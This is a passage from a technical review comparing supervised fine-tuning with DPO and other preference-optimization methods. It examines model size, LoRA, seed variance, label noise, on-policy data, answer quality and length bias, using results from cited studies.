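DPO's trouble with mathematics came largely from the reference model. Base models often answered a problem with only a number, even when the instructions asked for steps. DPO keeps the trained model close to this behavior, which hinders it from learning the step-by-step solutions DPO is meant to teach. Loosening this constraint with a smaller β helped slightly. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples for plain fine-tuning before DPO helped much more, and Raghavendra and colleagues report gains of 15 to 20 percent on tasks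 such as GSM8K.

RRHF may avoid this problem, because it has no reference model and includes fine-tuning from the start. Yuan and colleagues improved the base version of LLaMA with it, but they tested it on dialogue, where a base model's answers are closer to the right form.

Raghavendra and colleagues matched the size of the two methods' data budgets but never used the same prompt for both. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Even so, their results agree across several model sizes and two model families. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for fine-tuning worked best. With more, the best results came from a little fine-tuning followed by training on a larger amount of preference data.

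Results from a much smaller model look more favorable to DPO. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning alone reached 89.87 percent accuracy and DPO alone 89.46 percent, in one run each.

The task explains why the scores are so close. There are only two possible labels, so if the correct one has probability $p$, the wrong one has $1-p$. With $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two losses are

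$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log p=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z).$$

The second formula follows Feng and Yang's version of DPO, which omits the reference model. The two losses are identical at β = 1, and other values of β only rescale $z$. Lowering the wrong label's probability raises the right one's, so the failures that occur with longer answers can't happen here.

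### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest comparison of methods across model sizes, with about 240 training runs. Li started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them on GSM8K. Runs on models with up to 3 billion parameters updated all weights, while the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

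| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning beat all four ranking methods, and SimPO came last. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SimPO first and fine-tuning barely better than no training. SGRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples new answers during training, did best at 1.5 billion with 58.0 percent, but Li didn't run it on the two larger models.

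Fine-tuning's gain over the starting model ranged from 0.6 to 23.2 points across the four sizes, and DPO's from 3.8 to 17.9. By that measure, DPO was more robust. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but other things also differed between the runs and between the methods.

### The effect of answer format

The table uses strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.69 percent with strict scoring and 62.93 percent with flexible scoring, which also accepts other formats. Formatting therefore accounts for part of the large gains from 3 to 7 billion parameters. With flexible scoring, the gain shrinks from 58 points to 36 for fine-tuning and from 79 to 40 for SimPO.

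With flexible scoring, all three methods that Li tested reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 20 points, to 44.28 percent with plain fine-tuning, 42.91 percent with DPO and 40.56 percent with SimPO. The model did learn the format to some extent. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy slightly less than the other two methods, though each score comes from a single run.

The scoring rule also changes the result at 7 billion parameters.

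| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

After accounting for format, SimPO's lead over fine-tuning shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and a difference of 0.7 could easily be due to chance. DPO's lead shrinks by only about a third, from 7.4 points to 4.7, which is still about three standard errors of the difference.

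SimPO's strict score is higher than its flexible score, which Li interprets as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. It may also point to a flaw in the answers. The strict score can be higher only if flexible scoring picked the wrong number from some correct, properly formatted answers. This could happen if the model kept writing after giving its answer.

### Different answers for the two methods

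Plain fine-tuning used GSM8K's gold solutions, while the ranking methods used pairs the models had generated. A small model's own solutions are much worse than the gold ones, but a 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may write solutions that are at least as good. The gold solutions would then help less as the model grows, even if each loss works equally well at every size.

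A result from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, makes this explanation more plausible. Training an already extensively fine-tuned model further on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its scores on every task. Using DPO instead to make the model prefer those same answers to ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B strongly improved its mathematics and coding. *Olmo 3* suggests that the Qwen3 32B answers were weaker than what the model had already learned from, so copying them had nothing left to teach it.

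If the same is true of Li's largest model, fine-tuning failed because the model was already better than the answers it was trained on. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions would test this, since both methods would then learn from the same source.

The learning rate may also have held fine-tuning back. Li used $10^{-6}$ for every method, which is typical for ranking losses but a twentieth of the rate Yuan et al. and Meng et al. used for plain fine-tuning. The published configuration also implies that each run made only about 150 updates. The gain could therefore have been only 0.6 points because fine-tuning had hardly begun.

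### LoRA in the largest runs

Only the 7-billion-parameter models in the main comparison used LoRA, so LoRA could have caused the reversal. To test this, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Fine-tuning scored 18.04 percent, DPO 16.00 and SimPO 6.90, close to the scores from training all the weights. Li concluded that model size caused the reversal.

This check is weak for two reasons. Format errors dominated the scores at 3 billion parameters, which could hide an effect of LoRA on mathematical performance. Also, two of the three scores with LoRA exactly match those from Li's original runs, which trained all weights (18.04 for fine-tuning and 6.90 for SimPO). Two exact matches would be unlikely if the runs had produced different models.

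Feng and Yang found that using LoRA can matter more than the choice of loss. In their experiments with GPT-2, LoRA lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for plain fine-tuning and 1.6 points for DPO, while adding DPO after fine-tuning gained less than a point with or without LoRA. The slightly larger drop for fine-tuning could explain part of Li's reversal. But the difference is small, the runs were not repeated, and GPT-2 is more than fifty times smaller than the model in question.

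The comparison is also doubtful because the 7-billion-parameter runs took 330 minutes or more, while the 3-billion-parameter runs took 12 to 13. A model just over twice the size shouldn't take more than twenty-five times as long to train, and Li doesn't explain the gap. The largest models may have trained on more data, or the software may have run less efficiently. If the cause was more data, the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of training length.

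### SimPO far from its recommended settings

Li ran SimPO with a margin γ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, a twentieth of the lowest β that Meng and colleagues recommend. The preferred response's required lead over the rejected one in average log-probability, γ/β, was therefore 5, compared with at most 0.80 in Meng and colleagues' best settings.

A lead of 5 means the chosen answer's tokens must be, on a geometric average, about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. In practice, training never reaches this lead. SimPO pushes the two answers in a pair apart with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the current lead. This factor is 0.62 at a lead of 0 and 0.60 at a lead of 1, so SimPO pushes almost as hard on pairs that are already well separated as on pairs with no lead, and it has no reference model to limit the change.

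This could explain why SimPO did so badly on the three smaller models, but not why it did well at 7 billion parameters with the same settings. Neither result is good evidence about SimPO as its designers intended it. The failure at small sizes does show that a loss can look much less robust than it is when it uses a β carried over from a different loss.

### Variation between random seeds

Li found that the training software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. Most of these runs produced identical models. At 1.5 billion parameters, for example, DPO scored 51.18 percent with all three seeds.

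After fixing the error, Li repeated the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. Fine-tuning still beat DPO by 5.3 points, far more than the variation between seeds. DPO's average fell to 49.08 percent, and SimPO's fell from 43.44 to 38.67 percent. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the evidence for the reversal is effectively one run per method.

The repeated runs allow a rare direct comparison of how much fine-tuning and ranking methods vary between seeds. The table shows this variation as standard deviations in percentage points. The three-seed values are calculated from the individual scores using $n-1$, as is usual for small samples, so they are somewhat higher than the published values, which use $n$. The five-seed values come from a separate test of 20 methods that did not include plain fine-tuning.

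| Method | Three seeds | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | – |
| DPO | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| IPO | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| KTO | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| SimPO | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| ORPO | – | 0.60 |

DPO varied no more than fine-tuning across three seeds but three times as much across five, although the model size and task were the same. Standard deviations from so few runs are very imprecise, so chance alone could produce this difference. ORPO varied least in the five-seed test, and its average of 53.89 percent was the highest of the ranking-based methods and close to plain fine-tuning's 54.36. Like RRHF, ORPO includes a fine-tuning term, so this result modestly supports the idea that such a term adds stability.

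Two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.45 and 12.43 percent. Li suggests that stability may depend on model size, but two runs are too few to show this. The higher score is also identical to the score from before the fix, so it may not come from a new run.

### The test of 20 variants

In the five-seed test, Li compared DPO with 19 other ranking losses at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concluded that changes to the loss function matter very little. According to Li, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

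The reported standard deviations contradict that estimate. If two methods both vary as much as DPO, with a standard deviation of 2.27, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of

$$2.27\times\sqrt{2/5}\approx1.44\ \text{points}.$$

Because there were 19 comparisons, Li used a significance threshold of 0.0026 instead of 0.05. With five runs per method, a difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to count as significant. The true difference must be nearly 8 points to have an 80 percent chance of passing this threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.05, it must be about 4.6 points to have the same chance.

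The test was therefore too weak to rule out differences that most developers would care about. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points on average, and a variant called DPOP beat it by 3.9, and both might be real improvements. Among the methods that didn't differ significantly from DPO, averages ranged from 41.68 to 53.89 percent. That range gives little support to Li's estimate that the loss function makes a difference of about 1 point.

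It is also unclear whether the seeding error affected this test. Li writes that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that the seed had no effect on them. Yet the accuracy of every method has a standard deviation above zero. Identical runs should have had identical accuracy, because the models always picked the most probable next token.

### Results on other tasks

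The differences between methods on GSM8K almost disappeared when Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems they weren't trained on. Plain fine-tuning scored 27.04 percent and DPO 26.50, with the other three methods in between. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.01 and 59.48 percent, compared with 59.30 percent before training. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged between 68.38 and 69.09 percent, compared with 68.93 percent before training. No method noticeably damaged general abilities, so all of them share this form of robustness with fine-tuning.

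Li takes these results to mean that the choice of method matters only on the task used for training. That may be right, but short runs at a low learning rate would also leave other abilities almost unchanged. Longer training could produce differences between the methods.

### Models above 8 billion parameters

Rafailov et al. and Raghavendra et al. both left larger models to future work because of the cost. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 has been found that clearly pairs a model above 8 billion parameters with a matched fine-tuning baseline, although one may exist. Claims that ranking methods become more or less stable than fine-tuning in very large models are therefore extrapolations.

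*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides further evidence, in an 8-billion-parameter model, that DPO can help where copying would be expected to hurt. The researchers used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available fine-tuned model, to prefer answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over worse ones. The Qwen model's average score was 11.4 points lower than the Tülu model's, but the training raised the Tülu model's average by 2.1 points.

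This suggests how size could affect the comparison. As a model gets stronger, fewer available answers are good enough to copy, but weaker models can still supply pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Ranking methods would then keep working on data no longer good enough for fine-tuning. Their advantage would depend on how good the answers are relative to the model, so a large model with excellent training answers might show no reversal.

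## Experiments that vary the training data

Plain fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers, while DPO trains it to prefer one answer over another, so a flaw in the training data can ruin one method's results and leave the other's almost unchanged.

### What a flipped label does to each loss

Suppose an annotator marks the worse answer in a pair as the chosen one. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the truly better and the truly worse answer. Under DPO, a correct label widens this gap with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and a flipped label narrows it with strength $\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average push is

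$$\beta\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]=\beta\big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\big],$$

because the two values of $\sigma$ add up to 1. At the start of training both are 0.5, so flipping 20 percent of the labels cuts the push from 0.5β to 0.3β, a loss of 40 percent. The push reaches zero when $\beta\Delta=\log 4$ (about 1.39), as it does when eight of ten people prefer the better answer. A flipped pair then pushes four times as hard as a correct one, so one fifth of the data cancels out the other four fifths.

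On average, training still strongly favours the better answer. At a β of 0.1, training stops widening the gap between the two answers at 13.9, after multiplying the odds of the better answer against the worse one by about a million. The outcome is worse if the model memorizes individual pairs, because a flipped pair on its own keeps training the model toward the wrong answer without limit.

When 20 percent of the labels are flipped, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, by contrast, has an average gradient that raises the log-probability of the better answer with weight 0.8 and that of the worse answer with weight 0.2. These two terms don't cancel, but the model learns to give the worse kind of answer a fifth of the time. How much this matters depends on how bad those answers are. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the average rewards of chosen and rejected replies were 0.24 apart, so flipping a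 fifth of the labels would lower the average reward of the training answers by only 0.05. If the rejected answers were dangerous, giving them a fifth of the time would be a serious failure.

RRHF's ranking term is also fragile because even a few flipped labels pull the scores of better and worse answers together. If 20 percent of labels are flipped and the better of two answers leads by $g$ in average log-probability, the expected ranking loss is $0.2g$ when $g$ is positive and $0.8|g|$ when it is negative, so the loss is lowest when the two answers tie. With clean labels, the loss is zero whenever the better answer leads. A margin of the kind BRIO used would move the minimum from a tie to a lead equal to the margin. RRHF has no such margin, which may have made it less tolerant of noise. Its fine-tuning term still favours the better answer four times out of five.

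### Training on corrupted labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of wrong labels in typical preference data at 20 to 40 percent. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters, sampled eight answers to each prompt and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels they treated as correct. They corrupted up to 50 percent of these labels, trained with DPO, and ran each experiment with five to ten random seeds.

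When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 percent but did harm at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) offer a theory that fits this accelerating decline. They prove, for a simplified class of models, that a noise-corrected version of DPO at flip rate $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 6 at 30 percent, 25 at 40 percent and 100 at 45 percent. A dataset of fixed size can easily be large enough at 10 percent but not at 45 percent.

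The kind of error made little difference. Gao and colleagues tried random label flips, errors concentrated on close calls, and errors from an imprecise reward model, and all three did similar harm at the same error rate. Raising β or the dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random) didn't help and sometimes made things worse. Holding the model closer to its reference makes it learn less from correct labels as well as from wrong ones.

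Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels in a film-review task much like Yuan and colleagues'. They used GPT-2-large and scored the sentiment of its reviews from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with noisy ones after 1,000 steps. With noisy labels, IPO scored 0.82 and SLiC 0.90. The standard deviation across DPO's reviews was 0.32, about what we would expect if 12 percent of them scored 0 and the rest scored 1. So the noise probably made the model fail completely on about one review in eight rather than slightly on all of them.

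DPO's score also varied during the noisy run, falling from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400, then rising to 0.88 after 600. At 16 pairs per step, a full pass over the 10,000 training pairs takes 625 steps, so repeated pairs can't explain the low score at step 400. With clean labels the score stayed at 0.99 throughout, so the choice of stopping point evidently matters more when labels are noisy.

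Neither group fine-tuned a model on the answers that the corrupted labels marked as chosen, so the predicted difference between the methods remains mostly untested. The closest evidence is the mathematics experiment by Hiss and colleagues, which used random rankings, equivalent to flipping 50 percent of the labels. The random rankings barely changed DPO's score, which an average push of zero would explain. They lowered the RRHF variant's score, possibly because of the pull toward ties.

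### Corrections for label noise

The simplest correction, conservative DPO (cDPO), trains on a weighted mixture of both possible labels. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the DPO loss under the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss under its reverse, cDPO minimizes $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}+\varepsilon\mathcal{L}'$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the reversed loss instead:

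$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The two corrections have opposite effects on the average push, as their gradients show for a flip rate of 20 percent.

| Loss and labels | Average push at the start | Value of βΔ where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.50β | none |
| DPO, 20% flipped | 0.30β | 1.39 |
| cDPO, 20% flipped | 0.18β | 0.75 |
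| rDPO, 20% flipped | 0.50β | none |

On average, the DPO loss on noisy labels already equals the cDPO loss on clean ones, so using cDPO on noisy labels counts the noise twice. This makes the model less confident about every pair, which limits memorization but also weakens the training signal. rDPO's average gradient on noisy labels matches DPO's on clean ones. However, rDPO achieves this by enlarging the gradient from every pair, including those with flipped labels, so individual updates vary more and training needs more data.

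In the film-review test, cDPO scored 0.83, below uncorrected DPO, and rDPO scored 0.99. The order was the same on the Helpful and Harmless dataset with Llama-2 7B and an assumed flip rate of 10 percent. There, the improvement in win rate over the fine-tuned starting model was 39 percent for cDPO, 46 for DPO and 51 for rDPO. *PORT* (2026) describes cDPO as provably robust when the noise rate is bounded, but that description is too generous given these results and the bias in cDPO's average gradient. A weakness of rDPO is that its theory assumes the developer knows the flip rate. In practice someone has to estimate or tune it, which adds a hyperparameter that plain fine-tuning doesn't have.

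Protection against noise can also lower quality when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a variant called DPO-PRO at flip levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Reward models scored it above the other methods at every level, but a language model judge generally ranked it lower when there was little noise and higher when there was a lot. If 0.6 is literally the probability of a flip, most labels at that level are wrong, and a loss can do comparatively well there just by making the model learn less from them.

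Filtering the data is an alternative to changing the loss. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose two answers had clearly different rewards. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data, yet it improved results whenever the label errors were concentrated in pairs with similar rewards. Filtering did not help with uniformly random flips, because those are as common in clear cases as in close ones. The reward differences came from the same model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with a less accurate reward model should expect a smaller benefit. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most corrections only reduce the influence of a suspicious pair, without reversing its label or treating it as a tie. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes one exception, PerpCorrect, which uses differences in perplexity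 within a pair to detect and correct wrong labels.

### On-policy and off-policy answers

Even perfect labels are of limited use if the model would never write the answers being compared. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods by whether they use on-policy samples and whether their loss has a "negative gradient", which lowers the probability of some answers. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of chosen answers has neither feature, DPO has only the negative gradient, and PPO has both.

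The experiments used small artificial problems and two datasets for full-sized language models, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Methods that used on-policy sampling or a negative gradient generally did better than plain fine-tuning on preferred answers, and using both helped more than using one. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely gave the best answers, while the negative gradient helped most when the preference data lay far from the starting model's own answers. The result for the negative gradient is some evidence against the prediction, based on the squeezing effect, that off-policy data make DPO unstable, although a less stable method can still do better on average.

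Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to how each loss treats a set of good answers. Fine-tuning pushes up the probability of all of them. Reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses can concentrate on a few, which moves probability away from bad answers faster but makes the model's answers less varied.

On-policy sampling doesn't require new human judgements in these experiments, because a reward model trained on the original preferences scores the fresh answers. The gain comes from applying old labels to more relevant text. This also lets a model exploit the reward model's mistakes, as RRHF did with continuous sampling. Raheja and Pochhi describe a compromise called HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and uses fresh samples only to measure the KL divergence, so the model never trains on a reward for its own new answers.

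In one on-policy setup, DPO turns into plain fine-tuning. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider pairs whose chosen answer is fixed and whose rejected answer is a fresh sample from the model. The first training step shows why. Both log-ratios are still 0, so every pair has the same weight, and the average gradient from the rejected answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

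Only the gradient term for the chosen answer remains, and it equals the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The rejected answers add random variation to each step, but their contribution averages to zero. In later steps the weights differ between pairs, so the match is no longer exact, but Pan and colleagues conclude that the whole procedure effectively reduces to fine-tuning. A developer who pairs excellent reference answers with the model's own attempts may therefore be running a noisier form of fine-tuning that takes more compute.

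### How the quality of each answer matters

Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO learns from a given dataset, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the dataset draws the two independently. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

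If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, the target distribution of plain fine-tuning. At a smaller β, DPO exaggerates any difference between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose 60 percent of chosen answers contain a numbered list, but only 40 percent of rejected answers and 40 percent of the reference model's answers do. A model trained with plain fine-tuning would use a list 60 percent of the time. At DPO's optimum, the model would use one 77 percent of the time with a β of 0.5 and 99.95 percent of the time with a β of 0.1.

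Short training runs stop well before this optimum, but the formula still shows which way each method errs. The quality of the chosen answers limits how good or bad a fine-tuned model's answers can get. DPO can go beyond the chosen answers, exaggerating either real quality or a superficial habit.

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Improving the chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected answers had little effect. With the quality gap held constant, pairs of higher absolute quality also gave better results. Pan and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, but this doesn't establish how DPO compares with fine-tuning.

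The two answers in a pair must still differ meaningfully. *SeaPO* (2025) compared DPO and KTO on pairs whose answers might both be correct. DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO's improved modestly. Replacing the rejected answers with ones containing deliberately inserted errors raised DPO's average by almost 4 points.

Poor answers in the fine-tuning data can also harm a model later trained with DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added text from an untuned GPT-2-large to the fine-tuning data for film reviews and left the preference pairs unchanged. DPO starting from the resulting weaker model achieved clearly less reward at the same KL divergence. The difference disappeared once the divergence exceeded 10, so DPO could make up for the weaker start only by moving far from its reference model.

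### Learning from weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng and colleagues, has the clearest comparison of the two methods on the same data. They removed all answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on the chosen answers and, separately, trained the same two models with DPO on the full pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

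| Model | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score by 7.8 points because the model learned to imitate weaker ones. DPO using the same chosen answers raised the score by 0.6 points, so its main advantage here was avoiding that drop.

In a second experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers lowered its average by 1.2 points. Training it with DPO to prefer its own answers to those from the 3-billion-parameter model raised the average by 0.4 points, and reversing the preference lowered it by 0.7. The direction of the preference therefore matters, although differences this small could partly reflect variation between runs.

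Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for logistic regression. If a student model classifies 79.5 percent of cases correctly and its two teachers manage 66.7 and 59.7 percent, fine-tuning the student to match the better teacher would lower its accuracy to 66.7 percent. DPO-style training instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which points partly toward the correct classifier because one teacher is better than the other. That difference also contains the teachers' own errors, but in a model with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's errors. The guarantee covers only a limited amount of training, after which the student starts to absorb the teachers' errors, so even in theory the gain depends on stopping at the right time.

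To test how much better the chosen answers need to be than the rejected ones, researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and used them to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT. GPT-4o scored the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the trained model's own, so DPO was training the model away from good answers.

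Fine-tuning on the Qwen answers helped only when they came from a model stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen still beat fine-tuning on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. Tülu had already been fine-tuned extensively on strong answers, so further fine-tuning of the same kind had less to add. For each source of chosen answers, the comparison also used the best of the DPO datasets but had only one dataset for fine-tuning.

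These results seem to contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Geng and colleagues found that this quality matters up to the level of the model being trained and hardly at all beyond it, while the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers matters up to a threshold. Both findings could hold if the pairs Pan and colleagues tested already had gaps above that threshold.

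The Tülu experiments also provide evidence about label noise. In their best dataset, Geng and colleagues had labelled every answer from the larger Qwen model as the chosen one without checking it. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of these labels, but replacing them with GPT-4o's own lowered the average score slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9. DPO evidently tolerated disagreement on about a fifth of the pairs, although many of those probably contained answers so similar in quality that either label would do.

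### Dividing a data budget

Raghavendra and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning works best with fewer than 1,000 examples. They also found that splitting the data badly between fine-tuning and DPO wastes much of it. On summarization, helpful dialogue and school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for fine-tuning did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for fine-tuning. KTO gave similar patterns, so the result isn't specific to DPO.

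When datasets are compared by number of examples, a written answer and a preference judgement count as equally expensive. When GPT-4o produced the data, an answer cost $0.0023 and a judgement $0.0011. Published estimates for human work are $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer and about $0.67 for a judgement. The researchers recalculated their results for cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the money on fine-tuning data was worthwhile only when the budget was small or an answer cost much less than a judgement.

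The experiments don't show why preference data have so little effect below 1,000 examples. So few pairs may contain too little information, or a ranking method may need more updates than a short run provides. Extra passes over the same pairs would help separate these explanations, but the model might memorize wrong labels.

Preference data helped less in mathematics, where even the best division of the training data improved only modestly on fine-tuning alone. A worked solution shows the model every step, while a preference between two solutions doesn't show which step went wrong.

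### Longer rankings and partial orders

RRHF was designed for rankings of several answers, but most later evidence concerns pairs. A ranking of $k$ answers contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so going from two answers to five increases the comparisons from 1 to 10. *LiPO* (2024) notes the practical benefit that annotators can judge several answers after reading the prompt once.

One way to use a full ranking is the Plackett-Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi present as a generalization of Bradley-Terry. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the rewards of the answers from best to worst, the probability of that order is

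$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r_j}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of picking the next answer from those that remain. With two answers, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. Raheja and Pochhi also report that if annotators belong to groups with different tastes, pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal the mixture of tastes, and rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

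*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which introduced the PRO method, extended pairs from a preference dataset to rankings of three, four and five answers. The added answers came from Alpaca, ChatGPT or a mixture of models, and a reward model reordered each list. Longer rankings generally gave better results, and varied additions helped more than uniform ones. Part of the improvement could come from having a better answer at the top of the list, which plain fine-tuning could also use. But adding some weaker answers could help more than adding only strong ones, which suggests that the comparisons themselves help.

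*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) reports that its method, which optimizes a standard measure of ranking quality, consistently outperformed pairwise methods. A reward model produced the rankings used for training, so the advantage may shrink with human rankings, which are less consistent.

A full ranking also forces annotators to order answers of nearly equal quality, where errors are most likely. Suppose two of five answers are sound and three are wrong, and annotators err on 10 percent of the six comparisons between the groups and 45 percent of the four within them. The full ranking then has an expected error rate of 24 percent. Using only the comparisons between groups lowers it to 10 percent and keeps 60 percent of the pairs. *Rescue* (2023) takes this approach because people rarely agree on a perfect order. It trains the model to rank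 sound answers above erroneous ones and reports competitive results on its benchmarks. RRHF's loss is a sum over pairs, so it can use a partial order without modification by leaving some pairs out.

### Length bias and its corrections

If people or judge models tend to prefer longer answers, the chosen answers will tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and DPO can exaggerate this difference. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers moves the model toward their average length, but DPO can move it past that average, as in the example with numbered lists.

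Geng and colleagues produced this effect deliberately with the number of bold section headings, another surface feature. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings per answer before training. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. More headings counted as better in this test, so the result shows that the model can learn from weak examples. In ordinary use it would be a drastic failure, which fine-tuning on the same chosen answers avoids.

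In the control run, where both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO left the number of headings in the model's answers almost unchanged at 6.1. This suggests that matching chosen and rejected answers on length would remove most of the incentive to write more. However, matching means discarding pairs, and good answers are sometimes longer because they contain more.

Length normalization changes the loss, not the data. Suppose a chosen answer has 100 tokens and a rejected one 50, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-ratios rise by 1.0 and 0.5, so the margin in the DPO loss grows by 0.5 even though the model has learned no difference between the answers. If the log-ratios are averaged per token, both rise by 0.01 and the margin doesn't change. But normalization can't remove a real preference for length in the labels, because the model can still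 learn to favour wording typical of long answers.

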